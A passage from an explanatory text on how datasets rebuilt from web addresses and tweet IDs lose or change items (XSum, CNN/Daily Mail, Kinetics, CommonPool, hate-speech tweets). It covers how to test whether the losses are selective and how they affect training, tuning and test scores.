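Jones and colleagues reported a far higher figure in 2016, finding that three out of four references to web pages in scholarly articles led to changed content. They compared the text of the pages, so they could count changes that didn't affect the relevant information, which the New York Times reviewers ignored. The right standard depends on the dataset's purpose. A rewritten paragraph hardly matters if the task is to sort articles into sports and politics, but if the question is how many people died in an earthquake, one corrected number makes the recorded answer wrong.

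### One news dataset in several copies

An article that hasn't changed can still yield different text. A web page also contains menus, buttons and captions, and an extraction script has to infer from the layout which parts to keep. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) points out that the quality of a scraped dataset depends heavily on whether the pages fit its makers' assumptions about their structure.

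XSum is a dataset for training and testing programs that summarise news. According to *What is this Article about?* (2019), it contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, which its makers took from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. The first sentence of each article is the reference summary, against which a program's summary is scored, and the rest is the input.

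TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists XSum in its dataset catalogue, but users have to run the original download script themselves and put the result in a folder. Its counts are slightly lower than the published ones:

| Split | Published | TensorFlow | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 204,045 | 203,577 | 468 |
| Validation | 11,332 | 11,305 | 27 |
| Test | 11,334 | 11,301 | 33 |

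XSum's loss is 0.2%, which is very little for a dataset rebuilt from web addresses. Differences in the text are a bigger problem. TensorFlow offers an uncleaned version of XSum and a newer one without "web contents", so two groups that both used TensorFlow's XSum may have trained on different text.

In *This data is broken???*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the user mittu complained about very short entries in the copy there. The maintainers traced one to an article about children's services in Birmingham. The extraction script had kept the first sentence as the summary, but the rest of the "article" was only sharing-button labels, such as "Facebook", "WhatsApp" and "Copy this link". The program that loads the dataset deletes eleven fixed phrases of this kind, which left no text for a summariser to work from.

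Only three lines remained of another article, about a statue of a sailor from Bermondsey, probably because the page was built around a video. They were a date, a sentence about the sailor's part in the Zeebrugge raid of 1918, and a line naming the BBC reporter. The reference summary says that the statue honours the first London sailor to receive the Victoria Cross from King George V, which no program could work out from those lines. The eleven phrases are also specific to one design of the BBC's pages, so if a later rebuild used archived pages from a year when the buttons had other names, the labels would stay in the text.

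Taking the first sentence as the summary also assumes a particular page layout. *XL-Sum* (2021), which collected BBC articles in 44 languages, found that the first line often held the author's name or the date of the last change, and developed other rules for finding the summary. Two groups using different rules could get different reference summaries from the same BBC address.

### Items that exist but can't be fetched

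Sometimes the item is still online and unchanged, but the group can't get it. X's enterprise prices and YouTube's login checks both cause this, and *Public Domain 12M* mentions that Flickr has restricted access to Creative Commons photographs through its API.

Notices about restrictions can also end up in the dataset as text. *Multi-News+* (2024) lists examples of "articles" in Multi-News, a dataset for summarising several news stories at once. One is a notice thanking visitors for reading five free articles and offering them a subscription, and another is a message about ordering reprints from Dow Jones.

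Many websites use a file called robots.txt to state which automatic programs, or crawlers, may visit the site and which parts they may visit. The file isn't legally binding, but the big search engines follow it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply text for training language models. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) on sites that completely shut out at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. On the largest and most important sites it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and on the news sites among them from 3% to nearly 45%. The researchers forecast that a further 2 to 4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025.

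The restrictions differ by program. In April 2024, the most important sites in C4, one of the text collections, blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl's from 13.3% and Google Search's from 1.0%. What a group gets can therefore depend on the name its program sends to the site. According to Carlini and colleagues, the programs that download datasets ignore robots.txt, and img2dataset identifies itself as the Firefox browser by default. A group that respects robots.txt will get fewer items than one that doesn't, even on the same day and from the same list. It should log these items as blocked rather than missing, because another group may well have them.

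### Recovering items from the Wayback Machine

When an item is gone or blocked, somebody else may have kept a copy. The Wayback Machine is the obvious place to start for web pages. In April 2026 the Internet Archive checked the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's link-rot study against its collection. It found that 26% of the addresses were dead: 16% were dead but had an archived copy, and about 10% were dead with no copy in the archive.

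The rescue rate is lower in the part of Pew's sample that covers ordinary web pages. There, 27% of the addresses were dead, and the archive had copies of about half of those (13% of all addresses). For pages from 2013, it had copies of 38% of the dead ones. The rate is nearly perfect for the last three years of the sample, but only because the archive recently added data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. A group with a ten-year-old list should expect a rate closer to the 2013 figure, and a lower one for images and videos, which this study didn't count separately.

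Another 18% of the addresses still worked but had no copy in the archive. Anyone who finds such pages in a dataset can submit them to the archive's Save Page Now service to help the next group that tries to download the dataset.

An archived page needs its own checks:

- The date of the copy. It is part of the archive's address, so the Birmingham article in XSum, with the number 20170119144215, dates from 19 January 2017 at 14:42:15. If the archive has no copy from the requested date it returns the nearest one, which may be years away.
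- The content of the copy. The archive may have saved an error page or a login page. The Internet Archive's study relied on status codes and didn't look for soft 404s.
- Text that comes from the archive. Among the false articles in *Multi-News+* is a description of a crawl of the websites of the 115th US Congress, which somebody's extraction script took for news.

The archive can also be difficult to reach. CNN/Daily Mail is a large collection of news articles, originally built to test whether programs can answer questions about a text and later the standard dataset for summarisation. DeepMind's *rc data* provides a script that downloads the articles from the Wayback Machine, with a warning that some may be unavailable. The script can be run again to fill the gaps, and a list of the expected test files lets a group check which ones are missing. Checking against the list can't detect differences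 in the text inside a file, and the script requires version 2.9.1 of libxml2, the software that reads the web pages.

### Mirrors and torrents

Cho, of New York University, found it cumbersome to rebuild CNN/Daily Mail from the Wayback Machine, which was unstable and hard to reach in some parts of the world. He put his finished copy online, with about 90,000 CNN and 197,000 Daily Mail documents. A shared copy, or mirror, saves other groups from downloading the original pages again, but they may still process the text differently. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) gives 287,227 training articles as the standard split, while *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss* (2018) used a version with 287,113, perhaps because someone had dropped articles with no text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented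 Automatic Text Summarization* (2024) gives 286,817 training articles, and the total in its overview table is 412 higher than the sum of the three splits.

The versions differ more in content than in counts. The original release replaced every name with a code such as "@entity2", while later versions kept the real names. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) trains and tests on both and notes that scores on the two are difficult to compare.

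Cho did the same for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts. This time, he downloaded the stories on 20 December 2017 and compared the file sizes with those the dataset's makers had recorded. All but one were within 3.5%. The exception differed by almost 99%, so the file probably contained something else. Comparing file sizes takes minutes and catches the worst errors, but it can miss edits that leave a story about the same length.

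Instead of downloading Kinetics from YouTube, researchers can use the copy hosted by the Common Visual Data Foundation or one of several torrents. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, describe both as significantly more complete than what YouTube still offers, and used the foundation's copy. Yet the Kinetics-400 part of their experiment has only 218,371 training clips and 18,016 validation clips, 88.7% and 90.1% of the originals. That is slightly fewer than Smaira and colleagues could still find on YouTube in October 2020. Either the hosted copy was less complete than believed, or the team lost clips when processing it and merging the labels of several Kinetics editions. Either way, researchers who use a mirror need to count the clips, as they would after a fresh download.

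Torrent software checks every piece against a checksum, so all users get exactly what the first uploader had. But that copy may have been incomplete or of lower quality than the original, since people often shrink videos to save space. Before using any mirror, a group should compare the mirror's file names with the saved address list to find missing clips and clips that were never on the list. It should also watch some clips and check their resolution.

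Another test is to run a published model on the copy and check whether it reaches its published score. Prijatelj and colleagues did this with X3D, an action recognition model, and matched the published performance only approximately. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of collecting the dataset and to differences in how they prepared the videos. A large gap would be a warning, but you can't tell from a small one which of the two caused it.

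Groups often combine sources, for example by taking 14,000 validation clips from YouTube and filling in 4,000 deleted ones from a mirror. They should record the source and download date of every clip. Otherwise, if the mirror's clips are smaller and more compressed, a model may do worse on the deleted videos because of their poor quality, and the group may wrongly conclude that people tend to delete difficult videos.

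## Testing whether the missing items differ from the rest

A group that knows which items it couldn't get can test whether those items differ from the ones it has. The loss is *random* if items disappear independently of their label, difficulty and anything else that affects the score, and *selective* if some kinds of item disappear more often than others.

Random loss does little harm. If 4,000 of the 20,000 Kinetics-400 validation clips vanished at random, the other 16,000 would have about the same mix of actions and of easy and hard clips. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error of the score would rise only from 0.31 to 0.34 percentage points. Losing just 800 clips could change the score far more if models get most of them wrong, so the share of clips that survive isn't enough to judge a rebuilt dataset.

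### Retention by class, source, age and length

The simplest test is to divide the original list by some property and compare the retention of the parts. This only works for properties that the list still records after the item has gone:

- Class is the easiest, because the address list contains the labels.
- Source means the website, channel or account. For an image, the address contains the website. A tweet ID doesn't identify the author, so the makers must have recorded it.
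- Age can often be estimated. Since late 2010, a tweet's ID has contained the time of posting, and for a web page the earliest copy in the Wayback Machine gives a latest possible date.
- Length or size is available if the makers stored it.

Suppose two parts had *n*₁ and *n*₂ items at release and lost the shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p* is the share lost from both together. The two-proportion test computes

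*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

which is the gap divided by its standard error. If items vanish at random, *z* falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

The numbers in this example come from Klubička and Fernández (2018), *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*. They wanted to reproduce a result by Waseem and Hovy, who labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither and released the tweet IDs and labels in 2016. Klubička and Fernández requested the tweets from Twitter in May 2017, about a year later.

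| Label | Original | Available | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,559 | 11,104 | 455 | 3.94% |
| Racism | 1,970 | 1,942 | 28 | 1.42% |
| Sexism | 3,378 | 3,126 | 252 | 7.46% |
| Total | 16,907 | 16,172 | 735 | 4.35% |

The losses here are the original count minus the available one. The paper's own column of deleted tweets gives 22 for racism and 200 for sexism, which doesn't fit its other columns. (Eight tweets had both labels, too few to matter.)

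The loss rates for sexism and racism differ by 6.04 percentage points. Together the two classes lost 280 of 5,348 tweets, or 5.24%, which gives a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference and a *z* of about 9.6. Random deletion would almost never produce a gap this large, so the loss was selective, even though only 4.35% of all tweets were missing.

The result depends on how the items are grouped. In their experiments, Klubička and Fernández merged racist and sexist tweets into a single class of hate speech. That class lost 5.1% of its tweets and the rest lost 3.9%, which gives a *z* of only 3.4. Merging the labels hides most of the difference, so it's best to test the most specific labels available.

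Klubička and Fernández then trained the same kind of classifier as Waseem and Hovy, a logistic regression on sequences of up to four characters. It had an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.74 in the original paper. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech with the share of hate speech that the classifier finds.) The drop of 0.03 may not be due to the missing tweets, because the original paper didn't state which implementation it used, whether it rescaled the inputs or how it encoded the character sequences, so Klubička and Fernández had to guess. They expected the shrinkage to have little effect and considered the missing details a much bigger obstacle. Separating the two causes would require running the same code on the original tweets and on the surviving ones, and they had only the surviving ones.

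When a dataset has many classes, testing each one separately produces false positives. Comparing each of the 400 actions in Kinetics-400 with the average, at the usual 5% threshold, would flag about 20 by chance. But some gaps are too large to be due to chance. By October 2020, the rarest action had lost at least 97 of its 400 or more clips. At the dataset's average loss of 10.7%, an action with 400 clips should have lost about 43, with a standard deviation of 6. A loss of 97 is almost nine standard deviations above that, whereas the most extreme of 400 actions would normally be about three away. Kinetics therefore lost some actions faster than others, but the reasons can't be determined from the counts.

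### Accounts and websites that vanish whole

The two-proportion test, like the decay formula, assumes that items vanish independently, and the hate-speech tweets violate that assumption badly. Five people wrote all 1,942 racist tweets that were still available in 2017, and one of them wrote 1,927. The sexist tweets came from 523 people, but two of them wrote 2,284 of the 3,126. The *z* of 9.6 shows that this copy lost its classes at different rates, but it isn't evidence that racist tweets generally outlast sexist ones, because the survival of nearly all the racist tweets depended on one account staying up.

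The racist tweets had the best retention of any class in 2017, but almost all of them were gone some years later. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, requested the same tweets and found only 12 of the 1,970 racist ones (0.6%), compared with 69% of the tweets without the racism label. Users had deleted 38 of the missing racist tweets, and the other 1,920 belonged to suspended users, including the one who wrote most of them. The team had to drop racism and use the dataset only for gender.

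When a few accounts dominate a class, a better test treats each account as a single unit. A program randomly reassigns which accounts are missing, thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled data have a gap as large as the real one. If one account wrote 99% of a class, this test would rarely support a firm conclusion, and rightly so. A quicker check is to compare the share of tweets that survive with the share of authors who do. If the share of tweets is much smaller, the most active accounts have disappeared disproportionately.

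Images on the web also disappear in groups. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to download the small version of CommonPool in April 2025, and 2.7 million of the 12.8 million addresses (21.4%) failed. That is close to the 23% that Lee and colleagues found. Of the failed addresses, 1.5 million were on websites from which no image in the sample could be downloaded. The most common of these sites, which supplied 0.4% of CommonPool, now shows a login screen.

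Dead links made up 35.4% of the failures, and servers refused access in another 19.0%. Some of the refused images opened normally when the team tried them by hand, so the servers had probably recognised and blocked the download program. Researchers should run the retention test separately for each type of error, since a site that blocks programs may well hold different images from a site that has closed.

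### Comparing what survives with the original

Comparing retention rates by group can only reveal differences in properties that researchers thought to check. If the original content or its metadata remains, they can compare the missing items with the rest more broadly.

Zubiaga had kept the full original tweets about all 30 news events. Recollecting them from their IDs in May 2016 returned 119.8 million of the 147 million tweets, or 81.4%. The recollected tweets came from only 80.0% of the original users, but they included 86.8% of the hashtags and 89.8% of the web addresses, because many people post the same ones.

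Zubiaga compared 22 features of the tweets in two ways. One was Welch's t-test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same average, in this case counts such as how often each word occurred before and after tweets went missing. The text, hashtags and language showed no significant difference. Ten features, including follower counts, retweet counts and profile pictures, differed significantly in every period, and three more differed in some periods. Most of the metadata was therefore no longer representative of the original.

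Part of this is content drift, such as changes in follower counts. But a tweet's posting time can't change, and posting times also failed the test, probably because a smaller dataset has smaller counts regardless of which kinds of tweets are missing.

Zubiaga compared the re-collected tweets with 50,000 random samples of the original tweets, each as large as the re-collected set, and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same mix. Posting times and text both scored at least 0.999. The main exceptions were profile details that users change, such as screen names, which scored 0.588 for the 2012 collections. Zubiaga concluded that a researcher who recovers 80% of a dataset can expect the recovered part to resemble a random 80% sample.

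Passing Welch's t-test or the similarity test is only weak evidence that tweets were lost at random. The t-test, as Zubiaga applied it, compares average counts without matching them word by word, so it wouldn't detect two words swapping frequencies. The similarity measure depends mostly on the most common words, so a small group of tweets could vanish entirely and barely change it. Failing doesn't prove selective loss either, because content drift can make a dataset fail both tests, and a drop in size can make it fail the t-test.

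Even a group without an earlier copy of CommonPool can make a comparison, because its makers released the caption, the image size and the number of faces for every address, along with a score for how well the image matches the caption. Hong and colleagues used these to compare 1,000 images that they could download with 1,000 that they couldn't:

| Average | Downloaded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 390.2 | 404.0 |
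| Faces detected per image | 0.558 | 0.587 |
| Match between image and caption | 0.207 | 0.211 |

The missing images differ only slightly from the rest. They are about 4% larger, have about 5% more faces and match their captions about 2% better. The paper reports all three differences as highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but for faces that can't be right with 1,000 images in each group. Because the number of faces in an image is a whole number, these averages imply a standard error of at least about 0.022 for the gap, so a gap of 0.029 could easily be chance. Either the test used many more images or the reported value is wrong.

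Images whose captions mention invoices, credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, and those whose captions mention résumés failed substantially less often. The Wayback Machine had a record of 213 of the 1,000 failed addresses and 241 of the 1,000 working ones, with a similar spread of years, so the failed images don't seem to be older. CommonPool had lost a fifth of its images by then, much more than Waseem and Hovy's tweets had lost in 2017. Its losses were far from random by website, but much closer to random than the tweet losses in the other properties that the team could check.

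Researchers who don't have time to check every item can still compare groups by sampling each one separately. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a collection of documents from German academic websites, ranked by quality. It reports an attempt on 3 August 2026 to download 5,000 web pages from the top 10% of the ranking and 5,000 from the rest, and the same numbers of PDFs. Samples of 5,000 per group are large enough to detect a gap of two percentage points in retention. Overall, 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs could still be downloaded. An overall figure from such a sample has to weight the two groups by their true sizes (10% and 90%), because a simple average would give the top-ranked documents five times too much weight.

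### Posts that moderators remove

Losses are worst when a platform removes posts for the property that the dataset labels. Hate speech breaks Twitter's rules, so moderators are likely to remove a hateful tweet sooner than an ordinary one.

*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) measured how the share of tweets still available varied by topic. It used tweets that the Internet Archive had saved as they appeared, including ones that later disappeared. In October 2021, 61% of a random sample of tweets from 2020 were still available, compared with 70% of tweets about the iPhone and 15% of tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had suspended in large numbers in January 2021.

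Selective loss also changes what is left within a topic. Most of the people who promoted QAnon were gone, and many of the remaining tweets came from critics. As a result, the share of tweets with negative sentiment rose by 6.6 percentage points, although one might expect moderation to lower it. In an existing dataset of tweets about immigration, 45.6% of tweets depicting immigrants as a threat were still available, compared with 65.5% of those depicting them as victims. Threat was still the most common depiction, so a study that only needed the main ranking would have reached the same answer.

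Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, made a similar comparison across political science papers that had shared their tweet IDs. In May 2023, ten datasets on ordinary subjects had an average of 78.34% of their tweets still available, compared with 36.02% for six datasets on sensitive subjects such as hate speech, disinformation and terrorism. Both groups had an average publication year of 2020, so age doesn't explain the gap.

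Küpfer also tried to reproduce Kim's study of 215,923 violent tweets from around the 2020 US election. In November 2022, Twitter returned only 16.47% of them. Küpfer applied Zubiaga's t-test to equally large samples of the original and the surviving tweets, and this time it found significant differences in both the text and the hashtags. Women politicians attracted more violent tweets than men in the original data, after allowing for party, office and number of followers, but this effect was close to zero in the surviving data.

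Tweets also go missing for reasons other than suspension. Evans and colleagues checked 127,491 tweets from three datasets on hate speech and sexism and found 45.6% missing. Users had deleted the tweet or the account in 46.6% of those cases, Twitter had suspended the user in 43.0%, and the account had become private in 10.0%. One part of the data, on "benevolent" sexism, still had 2,411 of its 7,210 tweets, but these contained only 631 distinct texts because the others were retweets. Rebuilt datasets of tweets therefore need a count of distinct texts as well as a count of tweets.

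According to *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018), Twitter users targeted by hate speech were also more likely than other users to have suspended or deleted accounts, though less likely than the people who attacked them. In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) estimated that about a quarter of their 40,000 tweets from 2020 and 2021 were already unavailable when the paper introducing the dataset came out.

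However, moderation doesn't always remove the worst posts first, and the racist tweets that survived until 2017 are an example. A group therefore can't assume that the posts missing from its copy are the hateful ones, and it has to run the test again for every new snapshot.

### What the tests can't reach

A retention test may find no difference because the groups are small. The Kinetics-400 validation split had 50 clips per action. When about 10% of clips are missing, the retention of two actions would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the test to detect the difference. Pooling related actions or including the training clips helps.

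It is harder to test whether the missing clips were more difficult than the rest, because nobody can run a model on a video that no longer exists. Uploaders may be more likely to delete shaky or badly lit clips, but the address list doesn't record either trait. Every class could keep the same share of its clips while losing mostly the difficult ones.

A group with an older snapshot of a dataset, such as a 2020 copy of Kinetics, can check which clips are now missing from YouTube, run a model on both the missing and the surviving clips, and compare its accuracy on the two sets. This only tests for selective loss since the snapshot was taken, and earlier losses may have followed a different pattern.

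Dataset makers can make later tests possible by releasing information about the items separately. One of the datasets that Evans and colleagues checked has the text of the tweets in one file and the IDs in another, so anyone can compare the text of the missing tweets with that of the remaining ones. Kim's archive contained word counts for 5,000 of the violent tweets, which let Küpfer test whether the text had changed. The archive didn't show which account had posted which tweet, so Küpfer could only estimate how many tweets had disappeared through suspensions (about 53%).

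Known totals can also help correct for selective loss. Kim had published how often the violent tweets mentioned men, women, Republicans and others. Küpfer resampled the surviving tweets to restore those proportions and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The effect for women then no longer differed significantly from the original, though the estimate was much less precise. The correction works only if the surviving tweets about each group resemble the missing ones. The totals can't be used to check this, and the only direct check would be to read the missing tweets.

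## What the losses do to training, tuning and test scores

Missing items affect a score differently depending on which split they came from. Losing training clips weakens the model, losing validation clips may lead researchers to choose different settings, and losing test clips can change the same model's score. A group that rebuilds a dataset usually faces all three effects at once but can estimate each one separately.

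### A smaller training split

Some of the most useful evidence on training data comes from the makers of Kinetics. Smaira and colleagues trained I3D, a fairly small network for recognising actions, on the 2020 edition of Kinetics-700. They repeated the training with different numbers of clips per action and measured the accuracy each time:

| Training clips per action | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
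|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| 200 | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| 300 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 400 | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 55.7% | 54.0% |
| 600 | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| All (up to 1,000) | 59.3% | 58.2% |

Kinetics-400 started with an average of 616 training clips per action, so the effect of its losses can be estimated from the row for 600. A 10% loss from 600 would leave 540 clips. Linear interpolation between the rows for 500 and 600 gives a drop of 1.4 points in validation accuracy. But accuracy rises more from 500 to 600 than from 400 to 500, when the gains should be shrinking, so part of that rise is probably luck in a single training run. Going from 600 clips to all of them, about 780 per action on average, added only 1.2 points, and at that slope a 10% loss lowers accuracy by about half a point. So for this kind of model, losing a tenth of the training clips probably lowers accuracy by 0.5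 to 1.5 points.

Losing the same percentage of clips does more damage to a dataset with small classes, because the curve is steeper where clips are scarce. At 200 clips per action, losing a tenth lowers the score by between 0.8 and 2 points. In the worst case, too few examples remain to learn from, as with the 12 racist tweets that Evans and colleagues could still find.

Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020), in *AViD Dataset*, plotted accuracy on Kinetics-400 over time as videos disappeared from YouTube and described it as "constantly dropping". They don't say whether they retrained a model for each point or whether the validation set was shrinking too. The plot therefore supports the claim that accuracy falls as videos disappear, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from weaker training and how much from a changed test set.

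Their second experiment is better for this purpose because the test doesn't depend on YouTube. They trained networks on Kinetics and then fine-tuned them on HMDB-51, a much smaller set of about 7,000 clips of 51 actions. The table compares HMDB-51 accuracy after training on the Kinetics videos still available in 2020 with accuracy after training on the full original data.

| Network | First trained on | Shrunken copy | Original data | Difference |
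|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 72.5% | 74.3% | 1.8 |
| I3D | Kinetics-600 | 73.8% | 75.4% | 1.6 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Kinetics-400 | 75.7% | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Kinetics-600 | 76.2% | 77.2% | 1.0 |

The differences of one to two points are close to what the I3D curve suggests, but the number of missing clips can't be the whole explanation. By 2020, Kinetics-600 had lost only about half as large a share of its training clips as Kinetics-400, yet the differences are nearly the same for both. The original data were no longer available, so the scores in that column presumably come from earlier training runs, which may have used other settings. HMDB-51 is also so small that one point is at most 70 clips.

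Piergiovanni and Ryoo wanted to show that their new dataset, AViD, is a good replacement for Kinetics, but the strength of their case depends on which copy of Kinetics they compare it with. An I3D model pretrained on AViD scored 75.2% on HMDB-51, 1.4 points higher than one pretrained on the shrunken Kinetics-600 and 0.2 points lower than one pretrained on the original.

*MoViNets* reported all its Kinetics scores on the clips available in September 2020. The paper acknowledged that this put its models at a disadvantage against older work, but the choice was meant to make comparisons fairer for later papers.

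Some models lose little accuracy when 10% of their training data is missing. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) presents a classifier that stores summary statistics of its training data, so that users can later remove the influence of individual examples. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, its accuracy was 72.67% with all the training data, 72.65% after the random deletion of 10%, and 72.44% after the deletion of half. Deleting half of a collection of news articles lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The classifier was evidently on the flat part of its learning curve, where adding or removing data changes accuracy very little.

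A group that has lost 10% of its training clips to YouTube deletions can estimate how much this lowered its model's accuracy by deleting another 10% at random and training again. If accuracy falls by 0.8 points, the first loss probably lowered it by slightly less, because accuracy usually falls faster as more clips are removed. This works only if YouTube's deletions were close to random.

### Choosing settings on fewer validation clips

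Losing some of the validation split at random makes the choice of settings a little less reliable, but usually not by much.

AudioCaps, for example, is a set of AudioSet clips with captions written by people. It is often used to test whether a model can match sounds to descriptions. Its official validation split has 495 clips, but *Learning Audio-Video Modalities from Image Captions* (2022) had only 403, after removing clips that overlapped with another dataset and clips that were no longer online. Suppose setting A is truly one point better than setting B. On 5.5% of clips only A gives the right answer, on 4.5% only B does, and on the rest they do equally well. The standard error of the measured gap on *n* clips is then

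√( (0.10 − 0.01²) / *n* )

which is 1.4 points for 495 clips and 1.6 points for 403. B will look better than A in about 24% of cases with the full split and 26% with the smaller one. The split was too small for such a fine distinction from the start, and losing a fifth of it barely changes that. Two groups with different snapshots can still choose different settings, though, and their final scores may differ by a point without either having made a mistake.

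Selective loss is worse because it can consistently favour the wrong setting. Suppose half the validation clips were filmed indoors and half outdoors. Setting A classifies 80% of the indoor clips and 70% of the outdoor ones correctly, while B classifies 76% and 75% correctly. On the full split, B wins by 75.5% to 75.0%. If 30% of the outdoor clips disappear and all the indoor ones survive, A wins by 75.9% to 75.6%. A group with this copy would choose A and, on a test split with the original mix, score half a point lower than it would have with B.

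The Kinetics-400 test labels aren't public, so a group that doesn't set aside some training clips has to choose its settings on the same validation clips it uses to report its score. That makes the winning setting's score slightly too high. The excess is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of validation clips, so going from 20,000 clips to 18,059 would make it about 5% larger. An excess of 0.50 points would become 0.53, a change too small to worry about.

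### Splitting the survivors again

When a split has shrunk, a group may pool all the surviving clips, shuffle them and divide them into new splits of convenient sizes. If it then trains its model from scratch on the new training split, its test is still valid, but the score isn't comparable with older ones.

A group that draws a new test set from the surviving clips will get inflated scores if it uses a model already trained on the official training split. If the group drew at random from the Kinetics-400 training and validation clips left in October 2020, about 92% of the test clips would come from the old training split, so the model would already have been trained on them and their labels. A model that gets 95% of its old training clips and 75% of unfamiliar clips right would score about 93.5%, which the group might mistake for an exceptional result.

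The splits of Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-600 overlap slightly. According to *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (2018), some training clips from Kinetics-400 became part of the Kinetics-600 validation split, and a few validation clips from 30 actions ended up in the test split. The note advises against testing models on Kinetics-600 after training them on Kinetics-400, but says to expect "almost no difference in practice".

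A rough calculation supports this. Kinetics-600 has 50 validation clips per action, so 30 actions account for 1,500 of its 30,000 validation clips, or 5%. Even if all 1,500 had previously been training clips and the model scored 20 points higher on them, its overall score would be only one point too high. The real error was probably far smaller, assuming the old training clips came from about as many actions as the validation clips did.

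Replacing lost training clips with new ones from the same source carries a similar risk. Part of WavCaps, a large collection of captioned sounds for training, comes from AudioSet, the source of AudioCaps. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) found that WavCaps contains 173 of the 975 AudioCaps test clips (17.7%) and 638 of the 1,045 test clips (61.0%) in Clotho, a set of captioned recordings from the sound-sharing site Freesound. *Audio-Language Models for Audio-Centric Tasks* (2025), a survey, warns that such overlaps are common and can inflate scores.

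When Stroud and colleagues collected new videos, they left out any that appear in the Kinetics validation or test sets, as did Piergiovanni and Ryoo. Checking for overlap by video identifier misses copies. Smaira and colleagues found that people upload the same video to YouTube more than once and that compilations reuse clips from other videos, so they grouped similar clips and checked the groups by eye.

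### The same model on fewer test clips

In the example from the beginning, one group reported 75.0% on 20,000 Kinetics-400 clips, and a second group got 74% on the 18,059 it could obtain. To compare these results, we first need to know what the first group's model would have scored on the second group's clips.

The model classified 15,000 of 20,000 clips correctly, and 1,941 of the clips have since disappeared. If it was right on all of the missing clips, it has 13,059 correct answers among the remaining 18,059, a score of 72.3%. If it was wrong on all of them, it keeps its 15,000 correct answers and scores 83.1%. Its score on the remaining clips must fall within this range, whichever clips were lost. For *c* correct answers, *m* missing clips and *n* remaining ones, the limits are (*c* − *m*)/*n* and *c*/*n*, but never below 0% or above 100%.

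The exact change depends on how well the model did on the missing clips:

new score = old score + (*m*/*n*) × (old score − accuracy on the missing clips)

Here *m*/*n* is 0.107, so the score moves by about a tenth of the gap between the model's accuracy on all clips and its accuracy on the missing ones. If the missing clips are as difficult as the average clip, the gap is zero and the score doesn't change.

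Under random loss, the missing clips will be slightly easier or harder than average by chance. The standard deviation of the new score is then

√( *a* × (1 − *a*) / *n* × (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1) )

where *a* is the accuracy on the original set and *N* its size. The second fraction is the finite-population correction. The survivors are a sample of the original clips, and a sample that contains 90% of the clips can't differ much from the whole. For 18,059 of 20,000 clips and 75% accuracy, the result is 0.10 percentage points. (The standard error of about 0.32 points that one would normally give for a test of this size answers a different question, namely how well the clips represent all the videos that could have been in the test.)

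The second row below uses the extrapolation to late 2026 at a loss of 4% a year, which is not an actual count:

| Clips left | Lowest possible | Random loss, 95% range | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,059 | 72.3% | 74.8% to 75.2% | 83.1% |
| 13,600 | 63.2% | 74.6% to 75.4% | 100% |

Random loss therefore does almost no harm to a test set of this size, even when a third of it is gone. By that point, though, the bounds on the possible effect of selective loss are too wide to be useful.

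The second group's 74% is ten standard deviations below 75%, so random test losses can't explain it. Selective test losses could, if the first group's model had been right on 84% of the missing clips instead of 75%. A more ordinary explanation is that the second group had lost 10.6% of the training clips. By the I3D curve, that alone would lower accuracy by about one percentage point, so a group that followed the paper perfectly should expect about 74%. Random variation between training runs could also raise or lower the result by a few tenths of a point.

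### When the missing clips are harder or easier

Even moderate differences in loss between classes can change a test score. Suppose a test set has 10,000 clips of swimming and 10,000 of people shaking hands, and a model gets 90% of the swimming clips and 60% of the handshake clips right. Its accuracy is 75%. Then 241 swimming clips and 1,700 handshake clips disappear. The losses are random within each class, so the model still gets 90% and 60% right, or about 8,783 of the remaining 9,759 swimming clips and 4,980 of the remaining 8,300 handshake clips. Its overall accuracy is now 76.2%, a gain of 1.2 points with no change in the model.

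Averaging the class accuracies, weighted by each class's original size, recovers the 75%. This correction needs only the original class counts, which are in the address list. It doesn't work if the difficult clips within a class are the ones that vanished.

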